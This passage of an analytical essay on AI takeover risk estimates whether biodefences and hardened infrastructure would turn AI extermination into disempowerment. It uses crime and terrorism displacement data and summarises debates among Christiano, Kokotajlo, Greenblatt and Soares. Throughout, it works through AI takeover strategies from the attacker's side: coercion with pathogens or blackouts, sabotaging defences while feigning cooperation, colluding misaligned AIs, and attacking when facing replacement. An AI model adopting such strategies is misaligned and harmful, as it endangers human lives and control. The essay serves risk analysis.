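Research on ordinary crime covers far more cases and finds less displacement. Guerette and Bowers (2009), in *Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits*, reviewed 102 evaluations of projects that removed opportunities for crime, such as by improving security at cash machines. Many evaluators checked for several kinds of displacement, making 572 checks in total. They found displacement in 26 per cent of these checks. In 27 per cent, they found a *diffusion of benefits*, meaning that crime also fell in places or categories the project had not targeted. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *The Evidence on Displacement* breaks the results down by what the offenders might have changed.

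| What offenders might change | Times examined | Displacement found | Diffusion found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place | 272 | 23% | 37% |
| Type of offence | 140 | 26% | 16% |
| Target | 80 | 33% | 24% |
| Tactics | 49 | 22% | 12% |
| Time | 31 | 36% | 16% |

The 26 per cent records how often evaluators saw any displacement, so it is not an estimate of d. A project that pushed one burglary in twenty into the next street would count the same as one that pushed them all there. Thirteen of the studies allowed a comparison of amounts. When crime moved to other places in those studies, the increase there tended to be smaller than the reduction the project achieved, so d was usually below 1. An earlier review (Eck, 1993) found little or no displacement in 91 per cent of 33 studies.

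The table also shows that the even balance between displacement and diffusion depends on geography, because diffusion is more common than displacement only in the first row. An AI that turned from exterminating people to ruling them would be doing something more like changing its offence or tactics than moving to a new place. In those two rows combined, evaluators found displacement in 25 per cent of 189 checks and diffusion in 15 per cent. In a later review, *Spatial Displacement And Diffusion Of Benefits Among Geographically Focused Policing Initiatives*, Bowers, Johnson and colleagues (2011) conclude that displacement is "far from inevitable" and diffusion more likely, but they were also looking at movement between places.

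Researchers will also miss some displacement. Offenders may move to a town whose records they cannot get, or turn to online fraud or shoplifting, which victims often fail to detect or report. The true figures are therefore probably somewhat higher, though it is hard to say by how much.

The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing lists motivation, familiarity and opportunity as the main influences on whether offenders switch methods or stop. Career criminals and people with drug addictions are more likely to look for another way, usually one close to what they already know, while casual offenders often stop. When police and street closures disrupted a prostitution market in London, researchers found little sign that the women had moved elsewhere, and learned that many had given up the trade because it was no longer an easy way to earn money. After banks in New York and Los Angeles tightened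 security at cash machines in the early 1990s, robberies at the machines fell without a visible rise in bank robbery. These findings fit reasonably well with the terrorism studies, since an organised group with a political cause has more reason to keep going than a shoplifter and can usually plan more than one kind of attack.

### When the attacker can see the defence

Economists and political scientists often describe this contest as a game in which the defender moves first. In the models that *The Trade-Offs of Counterterrorism Policies* (2023) describes, a government chooses its policies and terrorists choose their attacks in response. Defensive measures increase the resources an attack requires or reduce its chance of success. Offensive measures aim to capture or kill the terrorists.

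An example with invented numbers shows how a visible defence redirects an attack. A terrorist group can strike an airport, where it expects to do $60 million of damage, or an embassy, where it expects to do $40 million. The group is either determined, and attacks whenever it expects to do more than $20 million of damage, or cautious, and attacks only above $50 million. The government thinks the two types are equally likely. Without defences, either type would attack the airport.

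The government now pays for some screening, which lowers the expected damage at the airport to $45 million. The cautious group stays at home, and the determined group still prefers the airport to the embassy. The chance of an airport attack has halved and no attacks have moved to the embassy, so d is 0. The government then pays for more screening, which lowers the expected damage at the airport to $30 million. This second round removes the other half of the airport attacks, but the determined group switches to the embassy and all of them happen there instead, so its d is 1. For the programme as a whole, d is 0.5.

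Expected damage across the two possible groups falls from $60 million to $22.5 million after the first round, but only to $20 million after the second. A government that knew only the average d of 0.5 would greatly overestimate the value of the last dollars it spent. The same could happen with defences against AI. The first masks might deter systems that were barely willing to attempt a takeover, so that later purchases would be used against systems that would attempt one in some form regardless.

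If the government had kept all of its screening secret, both groups would have attacked the airport and done $30 million of damage on average. With open screening the average is $20 million, because open screening deters the cautious group and secret screening does not. But if the government knew that it faced the determined group, secrecy would be better, because an attack on the screened airport does $30 million of damage and an attack on the unguarded embassy does $40 million. Guarding the embassy as well would at first just send that group back to the airport. To stop the group from attacking at all, the government has to bring the expected damage at both places down to $20 million.

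### Substitution among biological weapons

No dataset like the one on hijackings exists for biological weapons, so the discussion rests on history and reasoning about incentives. *Countermeasures & substitution effects in biosecurity*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, opens with a remark by Ken Alibek, a former senior official in the Soviet bioweapons programme, that an enemy who knows troops are immune to anthrax can plan to use smallpox or plague instead. The essay calls this *switching*. It uses *escalating* for cases where the adversary modifies the same agent until the countermeasure fails. Even a successful modification may make the weapon less dangerous to the world, because the attacker had to design around one more constraint.

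Research on defences can also give adversaries ideas. An *attention hazard* arises when defenders study a threat that an adversary was ignoring, fail to find a countermeasure, and so draw the adversary towards that threat. Even if the defenders succeed, the adversary may finish the weapon first. A terrorist group would probably use the weapon at once, while a state might store it for years, risking an accident or a war before the countermeasure is ready.

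The essay's most worrying case concerns vulnerabilities that nobody can fix. There might be ten possible attacks, for example, where defenders could quickly develop countermeasures to nine in an emergency, but the tenth has no countermeasure and nobody knows which one it is. An adversary choosing blindly has a 10 per cent chance of picking it. If the defenders research all ten in advance and the results become known, they will have solved nine problems they could have solved later and shown the adversary which attack to use. The chance of an unstoppable attack could then rise to nearly 100 per cent. This argument depends on emergency countermeasures being quick and on the adversary learning the results. If emergency work were slow, the nine early solutions would be worth much more.

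Countermeasures can also make the whole class of weapon less attractive. A country working on two agents might abandon both once its enemies can cure the disease caused by one of them. Better methods of tracing an attack to its source could have this effect, because they make biological weapons less useful for assassination and sabotage, where the attacker wants to stay hidden. They would probably do less to discourage a state that wants such weapons as a deterrent, since a deterrent works only if others know who holds it. According to the essay, most weapons capable of a global catastrophe would probably come from such states.

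How often an adversary switches to another method of attack depends partly on its staff. The essay offers a vague impression that many Soviet scientists were extreme specialists who each worked on a single microbe. Faced with a vaccine, a smallpox specialist would look for a way around it and defend the smallpox budget, even if the programme would do better to invest in something else. Escalation would then be a bigger danger than switching. The Soviet programme did try to get past smallpox countermeasures by making a hybrid of smallpox and Ebola, an attempt that falls somewhere between escalation and switching.

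One commenter disagreed and argued that switching to another agent is almost certainly much easier. Modifying a pathogen takes difficult original research, while switching may only mean retraining people to use known methods on an agent that already exists. Another replied that this holds only if the second agent is already about as effective as the first was, and that internal politics could keep a programme on the harder path anyway. The first commenter then conceded that the claim was too sweeping. The Soviets had done both, stockpiling many agents and also making some of them resistant to heat, cold and antibiotics. Adapting an existing agent might have been simpler when defenders had a new antibiotic, while choosing a different agent might be simpler when they can rapidly update vaccines. The commenters reached no general answer, and there may not be one, because so much depends on what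 the attacker already has and how quickly the defence can adapt.

Another comment pointed out that some attackers will not adapt. Many unconnected people might each make one attempt, perhaps with a weapon that happens to evade current defences, and never learn from the result. The essay recommends broad countermeasures over narrow ones against all these adversaries. A respirator works against any airborne particle, so an attacker gains little by switching from one airborne disease to another.

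Most of this switching does not change d when the attacker is an AI trying to exterminate humanity. If masks defeat its first pathogen but it kills everyone with a second one, or with drones, the probability of extinction has not fallen, so there is nothing to divert. Switching and escalating of this kind instead reduce how much extinction risk a defence removes.

### From people to an AI

Human attackers usually know only a few methods well. A hijacker may not know how to run a kidnapping, and a smallpox specialist may not be able to work with Ebola. A very capable AI would have less trouble learning the skills it needed to govern people instead of killing them, which raises d. It could also more easily find another way to kill everyone, so the defence would remove less extinction risk.

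Limited resources also hold human attackers back. Enders and Sandler found that terrorist groups cannot keep attacking at a high rate, because they use up their money, weapons and people and need time to recover. An AI that already controls factories and power stations could have enough resources to carry out a second plan after the first failed, so its d should be higher than a terrorist group's. But an AI at an early stage, with little computing power and few human helpers, might get only one serious attempt. If masks ruined that attempt, people could well stay in control.

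A terrorist group may take months to learn a new method after a defence appears, so studies with a short follow-up can miss part of the eventual switch. An AI that had compared every method beforehand could switch at once, which raises d. But if the AI is not already in control, the same foresight might deter it from attempting a takeover at all, which lowers d.

Terrorists probably have an unusually high d because they want attention. Hijackings, kidnappings and assassinations all bring publicity, and the first two also provide hostages to bargain with, so terrorists can substitute one for another. An AI may have no use for publicity, so its d could be much lower than 1.09. For its d to be high, extermination and disempowerment would have to be close substitutes for some other reason, such as both protecting the AI from being switched off. An AI that wanted people dead for its own reasons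 would gain much less from ruling them.

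## Would an AI barred from extermination settle for disempowerment?

In most takeover scenarios, an AI kills people because they could get in the way of its goals by switching it off, taking back its computers or building a rival. If the AI has another way to stop them, a defence that blocks the killing still leaves it in power, and the diversion ratio d is high. If killing was the only way it could win, the same defence keeps people in control, and d is low.

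### Other routes to power

Respirators do nothing against some of the ways an AI might take over. Carl Shulman, Thornley's co-author on cost-benefit analysis, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that an AI could do so through hacking, control of robots or bargains with human factions. Paul Christiano, who heads the nonprofit Alignment Research Center, described a political route in a lecture in Toronto in November 2026. He thinks an AI could recruit human allies and set people with conflicting goals against each other (Gibbs, 2026, *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*). If a government then tried to shut the AI down, ordinary people might not know whether the AI was causing the trouble or the government was abusing its power.

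*One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano, 2026) defines a takeover as AI systems being in charge on Earth, with anyone who wanted to stop them as powerless as one person trying to stop the US military. This does not require anyone to die, though Christiano thinks many deaths are reasonably likely. He thinks the 2026 attack by OpenAI's AI agents on the company Hugging Face followed much the same course as an attempted takeover. But those agents did not treat people as obstacles, so the attack is little evidence on whether an AI would rather kill people or rule them.

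An AI that fights a war may not need to kill everyone to win. Suppose it controls 0.1 per cent of the world's resources and destroys 99.95 per cent of everyone else's. It then has about twice as much as all the survivors combined, and its economy can outgrow theirs. Killing 90 per cent of people, or fewer, might be enough. The last few per cent are also the hardest to reach, because they live on islands, at remote research stations or in bunkers. Guesses in online debates about how much harder it is to kill 99 per cent of people than 90 per cent range from twice as hard to ten times as hard or more.

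A defence that protects only those last few people therefore barely hinders the AI. It can leave them where they are and keep everything else, so d is close to 1. A bunker for 5,000 people might turn extinction into disempowerment, while masks for the tens of millions of workers who run power stations, farms and armies might defeat the AI altogether. Two programmes that both prevent extinction could have very different diversion ratios simply because one covers far more people.

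The AI's second-best route may also be much less likely to succeed than its best, which would lower d. Suppose an AI would have a 60 per cent chance of exterminating humanity with a pathogen, and would rather wait than attempt anything with less than an even chance of success. Masks then block the pathogen completely. If hacking and persuasion offer a 55 per cent chance of ruling people, the AI switches to them, and d is 0.55/0.60, or about 0.92. If they offer only 30 per cent, it waits, and d is 0 unless its chances improve later. But an AI whose developers are about to replace it might be unable to wait, in which case it would take the 30 per cent chance and d would be 0.30/0.60, or 0.5.

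### Threats and gambles

An AI can also use a pathogen as a threat without releasing it. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Wiblin linked a rogue system's strong negotiating position to the fact that it cannot catch a disease. Unlike a government making the same threat, an AI has no population of its own to protect.

Suppose an AI demands control of a country's data centres and threatens to release a plague that would kill 80 per cent of the population. The government thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that the AI would carry out the threat, and will surrender if the expected deaths from refusing exceed 10 per cent of the population. Without masks, the expected deaths are 40 per cent, so the government surrenders. If everyone has a mask and the plague would therefore kill only 2 per cent, the expected deaths fall to 1 per cent and the government can refuse.

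The surrender would have been a disempowerment, because people would have lived on under the AI's rule. Masks can therefore reduce disempowerment as well as extinction. Suppose that in every thousand possible futures a stockpile averts 10 exterminations, and that in 4 of these the AI rules people instead. Suppose the stockpile also defeats 6 takeovers by threat. Disempowerment then rises by 4 and falls by 6, so

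d = (4 − 6)/10 = −0.2.

Snyder-Beattie's answer to Wiblin is deterrence by denial, which depends on his view that pathogens are easier to defend against than nuclear missiles. Some missiles will get through however much a country spends on defence, but he thinks fairly cheap measures can hold off a pathogen long enough to produce more expensive ones. The stockpile also has to be public because, as with airport screening, a defence can't deter attackers who don't know about it.

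Some biological threats would remain. *Mirror bacteria* are hypothetical organisms built from mirror images of the molecules in ordinary life. Immune systems might fail to recognise them, and they could infect crops and wild plants as well as people. Snyder-Beattie puts the chance that a release would be catastrophic between 10 and 80 per cent. He thinks respirators might help, but they can't protect crops. Even if the United States used all its antibiotic production against the bacteria, it could treat only about a tenth of its population. A government with a full stock of masks might still give in to an AI that threatened to release mirror bacteria.

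An AI could also threaten power cuts or drone attacks, much as studies of metal detectors suggest that terrorists moved from hijacking to kidnapping. How easily it could do so depends on its resources. A large drone attack needs factories, whereas a pathogen needs a laboratory, so masks would probably reduce a weak AI's bargaining power more than a strong one's.

A weak AI might also need mass death to take over at all. Snyder-Beattie mentions a suggestion by the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt that an AI might gamble on crippling humanity with biological weapons and then rebuilding from what is left. Suppose this gamble would succeed in 20 of every thousand futures, and that the AI would later kill the survivors in 10 of them and rule the survivors in the other 10. If masks prevent half of the takeovers in each group, extinction and disempowerment each fall by 5, and d is −1, meaning that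 one disempowerment is averted for each extinction averted.

This result holds only if the masks keep society working. If they save only a scattered remnant, the AI still wins, and some cases that would have ended in extinction end in disempowerment instead. A defence can also keep people in control without deterring an attack. An AI that faces replacement may attack even when its chances are poor, and masks then help by making the attack fail.

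### Killing everyone too early

AI Impacts, a research group, gives a reason to think that an early AI would avoid extermination anyway. If everyone died tomorrow, the power stations would stop, and so would the AI. The chips it runs on last about five to seven years. Making new ones takes one of the most complicated supply chains in the world, with only a few key firms at each step and much of the knowledge in the heads of experienced engineers. An AI that cared about the distant future would put that future at risk by killing everyone, because it would then depend on its ability to do work it had never done.

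AI Impacts considers several ways an AI could avoid this problem. It could practise the work first, but people would notice an AI making chips more easily than an AI hiding its goals. It might not care whether it survived, but an AI without long-term goals also has less reason to seize resources and kill the people in its way. It could enslave or persuade the engineers it needs, though it would need a great many people in many countries. An AI that managed this would be ruling people instead of killing them, so this possibility is a reason to expect disempowerment.

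A reader commenting on the post objects that AI Impacts never tries to solve the problem from the AI's side and so misses obvious partial solutions. For example, an AI might hoard spare chips and use the years they last to learn what else it needs to know. The commenter agrees that an AI would need the world to stay fit for people for some time, and thinks the interesting question is how long.

*How Could AI Kill All Humans?*, a post on Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, also argues that an AI that wants to survive needs people to run power plants and data centres. An AI indifferent to its own survival could release a bioweapon at once. Self-replicating nanomachines might let an AI replace human industry, but they may be physically impossible. Otherwise, the AI would have to wait, behaving well until companies had deployed it everywhere and it did most of the world's work, before it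 attacked anyone.

These arguments lower the starting share of extermination among early takeovers. In the earlier example with a 20 per cent chance of takeover, a forecaster who accepts them might cut extermination's share from 25 per cent to 10. The risk of extinction would then fall from 5 per cent to 2, leaving less for a defence to remove. When the total risk of takeover is fixed, the factor s(1 − s) drops from 0.1875 to 0.09, so the same spending moves about half as much probability. The diversion ratio hardly changes, rising from 0.80 to 0.83 in the nested model with a correlation of 0.8.

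Timing affects d more than this model allows for. If an AI must wait until robots can run its power stations, then by the time it can kill everyone and survive, it probably controls most of the economy. Blocking the killing at that stage leaves it in charge, so d is close to 1. The exception is an AI that doesn't care whether it survives. If it killed everyone, nobody would be left in power. A defence that stopped it would mostly preserve human control, so d would be near 0.

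Dependence on people also makes an early AI's threats less credible. A system that needs human engineers would harm itself by releasing a plague, so a government might doubt the threat and refuse its demands. But a system that expects its operators to switch it off within the hour has little to lose by carrying out the threat.

### The dispute over *AI 2027*

All this assumes the defences work. Vitalik Buterin argued that they could in his July 2025 reply to *AI 2027*. Kokotajlo reposted the essay on LessWrong as *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027* and answered it point by point.

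Buterin accepts the scenario's rapid progress for the sake of argument but objects that only one side benefits from it. The leading AI gains almost godlike powers while everyone else's defences stay roughly where they were, even though scientists in the same scenario have cured cancer and ageing by 2029. He argues that if the strongest AI can cover fields and forests with factories by 2030, the second strongest can fit filters, lamps and sensors in people's buildings. He guesses that such defences could slow a disease by a factor of 10 to 20. He gets this by multiplying a factor of four for better air, three for immediate warnings to infected people, and one and a half for even a crude boost to the immune system.

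He is similarly hopeful about hacking and persuasion. Software developers with their own superhuman bug-finder could remove flaws before releasing code, so the advantage would eventually pass to the defender. People could use an AI on their own devices to warn them of manipulation. He admits that few would do so in time, but thinks it might be enough if politicians, civil servants and key programmers did. His argument about deterrence requires only that the AI couldn't count on a clean victory, though he doesn't expect humans to win cleanly either.

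The objection that AI systems would build these defences themselves holds only if they could get away with sabotage, and Kokotajlo described how they could. The AIs would run plenty of showy defensive projects and neglect the few that could stop them, and people would never agree that this neglect proved bad intent. Tom Davidson suggested asking the AI for its 50 best ideas for defence, asking human experts for theirs, and treating a great idea missing from the AI's list as a warning. Kokotajlo doubted this would work, because outside experts could already list good governance reforms that OpenAI isn't making, and that doesn't put much pressure on the company. Lukas Finnveden answered that a company's staff have far more power over their AI systems than a few nonprofits have over OpenAI. Kokotajlo accepted this for a company where everyone distrusts the AI and wants the defences, but he had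 imagined one whose leaders trust it.

If the sabotage succeeds, the defence removes no extinction risk, so there is none to divert and the money is wasted. Another commenter, Viliam, imagined a subtler trap, in which the AI invents a deadly virus and then produces filters that stop every virus except that one. Masks bought before such an AI exists should avoid this trap. But Viliam also suggested that the AI could keep a list of everyone who uses filters and have them shot when it releases the virus.

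Kokotajlo's other main reply matters more for d. He agrees that the defences could prevent a single knockout blow and that a real conflict would probably be messier than the one in the scenario, but he doesn't think the defences would stop Consensus-1 from winning the war. France could have a power grid that no AI can hack and still lose to an army of robots and drones built in America and China. More people would survive the first strike. If the AI left them alive after winning, d would be close to 1, but if it hunted them down, the defences would only have delayed their deaths.

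To stay in control, people would probably need an AI of similar strength on their side. Kokotajlo thinks they are unlikely to have one. He expects the leading companies to merge with their rivals or drive them out of business, and he fears that even a friendly AI six months behind would lose. He would be more optimistic if several American companies were within three months of each other, but at least one would still need an aligned AI. He expects the extra work of aligning it to put that company more than three months behind. Davidson finds a six-month gap less worrying, because physical infrastructure takes years to build.

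Finnveden adds that several misaligned AIs could cooperate against humanity and split the gains. Davidson asks why one of them wouldn't inform on the others in exchange for a deal with humans, who can back their promises with courts and might not have to offer much. Thane Ruthenis replies that people could not enforce a deal with a superintelligence or check that it was genuine. Finnveden favours offering deals, but he thinks it less than 50% likely that people would credibly offer a large share of all future resources, even if doing so would prevent a takeover.

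Buterin's claim that a clean extermination would be hard holds up against much of this criticism, at least for defences the AI did not build. The claim that defences would keep people in charge is much weaker, because it depends on a friendly AI of comparable strength or a deal with an unfriendly one. In a world like that of *AI 2027*, working defences would therefore mostly change how the catastrophe happens.

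### Hardened infrastructure

Infrastructure hardening needs separate treatment because an AI uses power stations and networks too.

An AI that can black out a country in winter can demand a great deal from its government. A grid that the AI cannot break into removes this threat and prevents some of the surrenders that would have followed. It also deprives the AI of a tool it would need to govern. Both effects reduce disempowerment, so they lower d.

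But hardening also preserves an economy worth seizing. An AI that could defeat a country's government might hold back if the fighting would wreck a fragile grid and shut down its own data centres. Hardening the grid to survive the fighting would remove this reason for restraint, which raises d.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that hardening averts 10 exterminations in every thousand futures, and that in 5 of those 10 the AI rules people instead. If hardening also prevents 6 takeovers by threat and makes 3 new ones possible, disempowerment rises by 5 − 6 + 3 = 2, and d is 0.2. If it prevents 2 and makes 8 possible, disempowerment rises by 5 − 2 + 8 = 11, and d is 1.1. Without better evidence on how often each effect occurs, we cannot be sure that hardening lowers the total risk of takeover.

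The kind of hardening matters a good deal. Masks for grid engineers keep the power on and leave the AI dependent on living people. Robots that can repair the grid without engineers also keep the power on, but spending on them could easily do harm, because they remove one of the AI's main reasons not to kill everyone and so could raise the risk of extinction. A rule that several employees must act together protects against an AI tricking one of them, but it may delay people who want to cut the AI's power in an emergency. Backup generators at the AI's data centre would delay them further. Hardening probably has a low d when it keeps people in control of the grid and lets them disconnect data centres quickly.

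### A range for each level of capability

The arguments for a high d mostly concern strong AI systems, and those for a low d mostly concern weak ones. In the table, a weak AI depends on human workers and would lose an open fight. A comparable AI is about as strong as the governments, companies and friendly AI systems that oppose it. An overwhelming AI already rules or could take power by several routes. The ranges are for biodefence and are judgements, not measurements.

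| The AI's strength | Usual result of blocking extermination | Judged range for d |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | Its one serious attempt or threat fails | −1 to 0.3 |
| Comparable | It tries a less certain route, or waits | 0.3 to 0.9 |
| Overwhelming | It stays in power | 0.95 to 1 |

For a weak AI, the bottom of the range comes from the gamble in which masks avert one subjugation for every extinction. The top allows for an AI that finds human allies after its pathogen fails. The range for a comparable AI is wide because it depends heavily on how good the AI's second-best route is and whether it can safely wait. It covers both the 0.5 for the AI that faces replacement and the 0.80 from the nested model. The range for an overwhelming AI is just below 1, in case its control is weaker than it looks and the survivors can exploit that.

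Masks may also do very little against an overwhelming AI. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025) sets out the view of researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who expect human extinction if anyone builds a superintelligence with anything like current methods. If they are right, nearly all takeovers by such a system would end in extermination, and a modest defence is unlikely to change that. The little extinction risk it did remove would still become a risk of disempowerment.

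The value of d for a whole programme is an average over the three kinds of AI, weighted by how much extinction risk the defence removes from each. These weights can differ a lot from how likely each kind is. The midpoints of the ranges for d are −0.35 for weak systems, 0.6 for comparable ones and 0.975 for overwhelming ones. If half of the removed risk comes from weak systems, 40 per cent from comparable ones and 10 per cent from overwhelming ones, d is about 0.16. If the shares for weak and overwhelming systems are swapped, d is about 0.69.

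The speed of AI progress affects these shares. In *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), an interview published the week after the lectures, Christiano gives roughly a one in three chance of superintelligence within a year if development does not slow down. He puts the risk of a takeover in that year closer to 10 per cent than to 1 per cent. If AI systems go from weak to overwhelming that quickly, weak systems have little time to attempt a takeover, and more of the danger comes from systems that could rule whether or not people have masks. A slower transition leaves more time to build a stockpile and more years in which it could defeat an attack outright.

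## Would people who survive a takeover stay alive, or regain control?

Someone who survives a takeover by wearing a respirator may die a few years later, when the AI builds factories over her farmland. Or her great-grandchildren may regain control. The formula for G left out both possibilities because it treated every disempowerment as permanent.

The *later-death risk*, r, is the chance that people who survive a takeover all die afterwards because of the AI. The *recovery chance*, q, is the chance that they or their descendants regain control of humanity's future instead. Permanent subjugation takes the remaining probability, 1 − r − q. A later extinction is worth 0, like an immediate one, and a good future after recovery is worth 1. The average value of disempowerment is therefore

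v* = q + (1 − r − q)·v,

and v* takes the place of v in the formula for G. The numbers below are illustrative.

| Later-death risk r | Recovery chance q | v* at v = 0.9 | v* at v = 0.01 | v* at v = −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.01 | −1 |
| 0.2 | 0 | 0.72 | 0.008 | −0.8 |
| 0.2 | 0.02 | 0.722 | 0.028 | −0.76 |
| 0.95 | 0 | 0.045 | 0.0005 | −0.05 |
| 0.95 | 0.02 | 0.047 | 0.020 | −0.01 |

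If people who survive a takeover are likely to die later, the value of surviving it moves towards 0, the value of extinction, whatever value v someone gives to life under AI rule. Replacing extinction with a survivable takeover then loses most of its benefit for someone who thinks AI rule is nearly as good as freedom, and most of its harm for someone who thinks AI rule is worse than extinction. A small chance of regaining control matters mainly to people who put v close to 0.

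These corrections assume that d describes the world just after the takeover. If a forecaster counts a case as disempowerment only when people are still alive centuries later, the forecast already allows for later deaths, and the forecaster should not apply r as well.

### Greenblatt's estimate

Ryan Greenblatt, who suggested that an AI might gamble on crippling humanity with biological weapons, has estimated how many people a takeover would kill and by what means. In *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, published by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, he guesses that a takeover has about a 25 per cent chance of causing extinction and would kill, on average across the ways it could go, about half of all living people. He calls the notes low-effort and the subject very speculative. His definition of takeover is close to the one used here, and he counts an extinction only if the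 takeover causes it within 300 years.

Most of the danger in Greenblatt's estimate comes after the AI has taken control. It might then expand its industry until the oceans boil, and people would die as a by-product. Greenblatt assumes that this would kill everyone unless the AI had some reason to keep people alive. He gives an 85 per cent chance that it would have at least a small reason, and a 20 per cent chance that a small reason would not be enough. Multiplying 0.85 by 0.8 gives about a 70 per cent chance that people survive the expansion in large numbers. He raises this slightly because some AIs might care about people a lot and others might not want to grow quickly. That leaves a 25 per cent chance that industrial expansion kills a large fraction of humanity, including a 15 per cent chance that it kills everyone.

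An AI might also want people dead, or want to alter them in ways they would consider as bad as death. Humans feature heavily in AI training data, so a system could pick up strong and strange preferences about them. Greenblatt thinks this is unlikely, since an AI that reflected on its goals would probably settle on something less specific than the fate of the people now alive.

The remaining cause of death is the takeover itself, including people the AI kills to win or to secure its power, and people who die in failed attempts along the way. Greenblatt thinks it could kill most of humanity or almost nobody. His estimates for this cause assume that industrial expansion does not later kill everyone.

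| Cause of death | Chance of extinction | Wider toll |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial expansion | 15% | 25% chance that a large fraction dies |
| Active motives | 4% | 8% chance of many deaths |
| The takeover itself | 5% | About 25% of people die in expectation |

The chances of extinction add up to 24 per cent, which he rounds to 25. In the other 75 per cent of takeovers, he expects about 35 per cent of people to die on average. That adds roughly another 25 percentage points to the expected share of people who die, bringing the total to about half.

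Defences that people set up beforehand mainly address the takeover itself. Respirators wouldn't help if the oceans boiled, and an AI that had held unchallenged power for years could find a way around masks if it wanted people dead. On Greenblatt's numbers, such defences therefore apply to about a fifth of the extinction risk (5 of 24 percentage points).

Stockpiles could prevent far more deaths than the chance of extinction suggests. If the expected death toll is a quarter of eight billion people, that is two billion deaths. The 5 per cent chance of extinction accounts for only 0.4 billion of them, and the other 1.6 billion occur in cases where part of humanity survives. No stockpile would save all of these people, but most of the lives it did save would be in cases that don't count as extinction. Some of those people would even stay free, because Greenblatt includes deaths from failed takeover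 attempts, after which humans may still be in charge.

People disagree about how many would die in the takeover itself. Greenblatt relies partly on the history of human coups, which often kill few people. In the comments on *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, a reader objects that coup leaders limit the killing because they want a population to rule, while an AI might have no use for one. Another commenter worries that an AI could trick governments into a nuclear war and rebuild with robots afterwards. Greenblatt guesses that a large nuclear exchange would kill less than a quarter of humanity. Respirators would save few people in such a war, but hardened food and power supplies might save many from the famine that followed.

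By the same estimates, about 95 of every 100 takeovers leave some people alive at first. In about 19 of those 95, the AI later kills everyone, either through industrial expansion or from active motives. The later-death risk, r, is therefore 19/95, or 0.2.

This average is probably too low for the people a defence saves from extermination, because an AI that has tried to kill everyone may try again. It might stop trying once it felt secure if it wanted only to remove a threat, but it would keep looking for a way if it wanted people dead as an end in itself. For example, if half of the AIs that masks thwarted wanted only security (r = 0.2) and half wanted people dead (r = 1), the later-death risk for the people whom masks saved would be 0.6.

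Greenblatt has also become somewhat less optimistic. In a later comment he put the chance that industrial expansion kills over half of humanity at perhaps 35 per cent, and the chance of something like extinction at perhaps 25 per cent. It is unclear from his wording whether the second figure also refers to industrial expansion. If it does, r rises from 0.2 to about 0.3.

### What it would cost to spare people

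Greenblatt expects an AI to keep survivors alive in most cases because it would have to give up very little to do so. The main loss would come from delay, since the universe is expanding and an AI that wants to settle other galaxies loses a few of them for every month it waits. Greenblatt thinks the AI could grow at full speed until it had enough industry to build shelters, pause while it moved people into them, then resume. He expects the pause to last less than a month, and very probably less than a year. Either way, the AI would lose well under a billionth of the resources it would eventually control.

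Leaving the Earth habitable would use more of the AI's resources, because the AI would have to do more of its building in space. Greenblatt estimates that this would delay the AI by under three years, and probably under one, which amounts to only around a billionth of its resources. Scanning people's brains and running them as software might take a trillionth. He counts such a scan as death if the person would not accept it even after reflection.

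Keeping people alive would take so little of the AI's resources that a slight motive could be enough. The AI might care a little about people because of its training, or expect a reward from someone else, such as aliens who would be glad to find humans alive. Greenblatt includes *acausal trade*, in which two parties who can never communicate each do what the other wants because each can predict how the other will behave. The AI might trade in this way with a distant civilisation that cared about humans. Much of Greenblatt's optimism depends on this kind of trade, which nobody has observed. In the comments he put about 35 per cent on the AI caring enough, without any trade, to spend a ten-billionth of its resources on human survival. He put about 75 per cent on trade giving it sufficient reason, provided that the AI cares about acausal trade and nobody offers more for a different outcome.

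His argument has several exceptions. An impatient AI might see a month's delay as a serious loss, although it would also have less reason to seize power for the sake of the distant future. Several AIs might be racing to grab territory, and any that stopped to build shelters would lose a large share to the others. Or an AI might care slightly about people but neglect to help them, as companies often neglect cheap good deeds unrelated to their business. Caring slightly would also do little to protect people while the AI was still fighting for power, because killing them might improve its chances by much more than a billionth.

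One commenter questions whether an AI that cares slightly about humans would give up a small share of its resources for them. A shopper who values peaches at $5 and apples at five cents buys only peaches, rather than spending 1 per cent of her fruit budget on apples. Similarly, an AI that slightly preferred a world with humans might still give them up for one more galaxy, since even a billionth of its resources is an enormous amount. Greenblatt replies that he means an AI willing to give up that billionth, however large it is. He thinks this kind of caring is natural, because even people who like to maximise the total good would probably not wipe out an inhabited planet to gain a galaxy. His reply answers the logical objection but doesn't establish how often training would produce that kind of caring.

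Another commenter accepts that a little care would be enough but puts the chance of it at no more than 10 to 15 per cent. The estimate includes about 1 per cent for preferences left over from training, 1 per cent for trade with humans in other branches of the universe who kept control of their AI, and 5 to 10 per cent for dealings with aliens. The commenter argues that there would probably be no takeover if developers managed to make an AI care about people in the right way. Greenblatt assumes that people die if the AI has no reason to keep them alive. On that assumption, replacing his 85 per cent with the commenter's figure raises r from 0.2 to at least 0.85.

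### Soares and Christiano

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute thinks an AI would kill everyone. His essay *But why would the AI kill us?* considers an AI that is completely indifferent to people. Such an AI could burn plants and animals for energy to get started sooner. If it enclosed the sun to collect its light, the Earth would freeze. Humans could also build another superintelligence, and Soares thinks killing them would be easier than watching them forever. The AI would not keep humans to trade with either, since it could rearrange their atoms into better trading partners. Some people still keep horses because they like them, but Soares argues that making an AI care about humans even slightly is almost as hard as solving the whole alignment problem.

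Paul Christiano, replying to Soares's essay, thinks a takeover has about a 50 per cent chance of killing billions of people, not 99 per cent. He estimates that killing everyone would gain an AI between a billionth and a trillionth of its eventual resources. A trillionth of humanity's present resources is about $100 a year, and people spend far more than that on respecting gods they doubt exist or treating fictional characters well. A strong AI could also guard against human resistance with less than a trillionth of its resources. Another participant adds that it would have enough resources for several superintelligent police per living person. With so little to gain, Christiano argues, even a tiny preference for or against human survival would matter more than the resources, so Soares's points about energy do little to settle whether people would survive.

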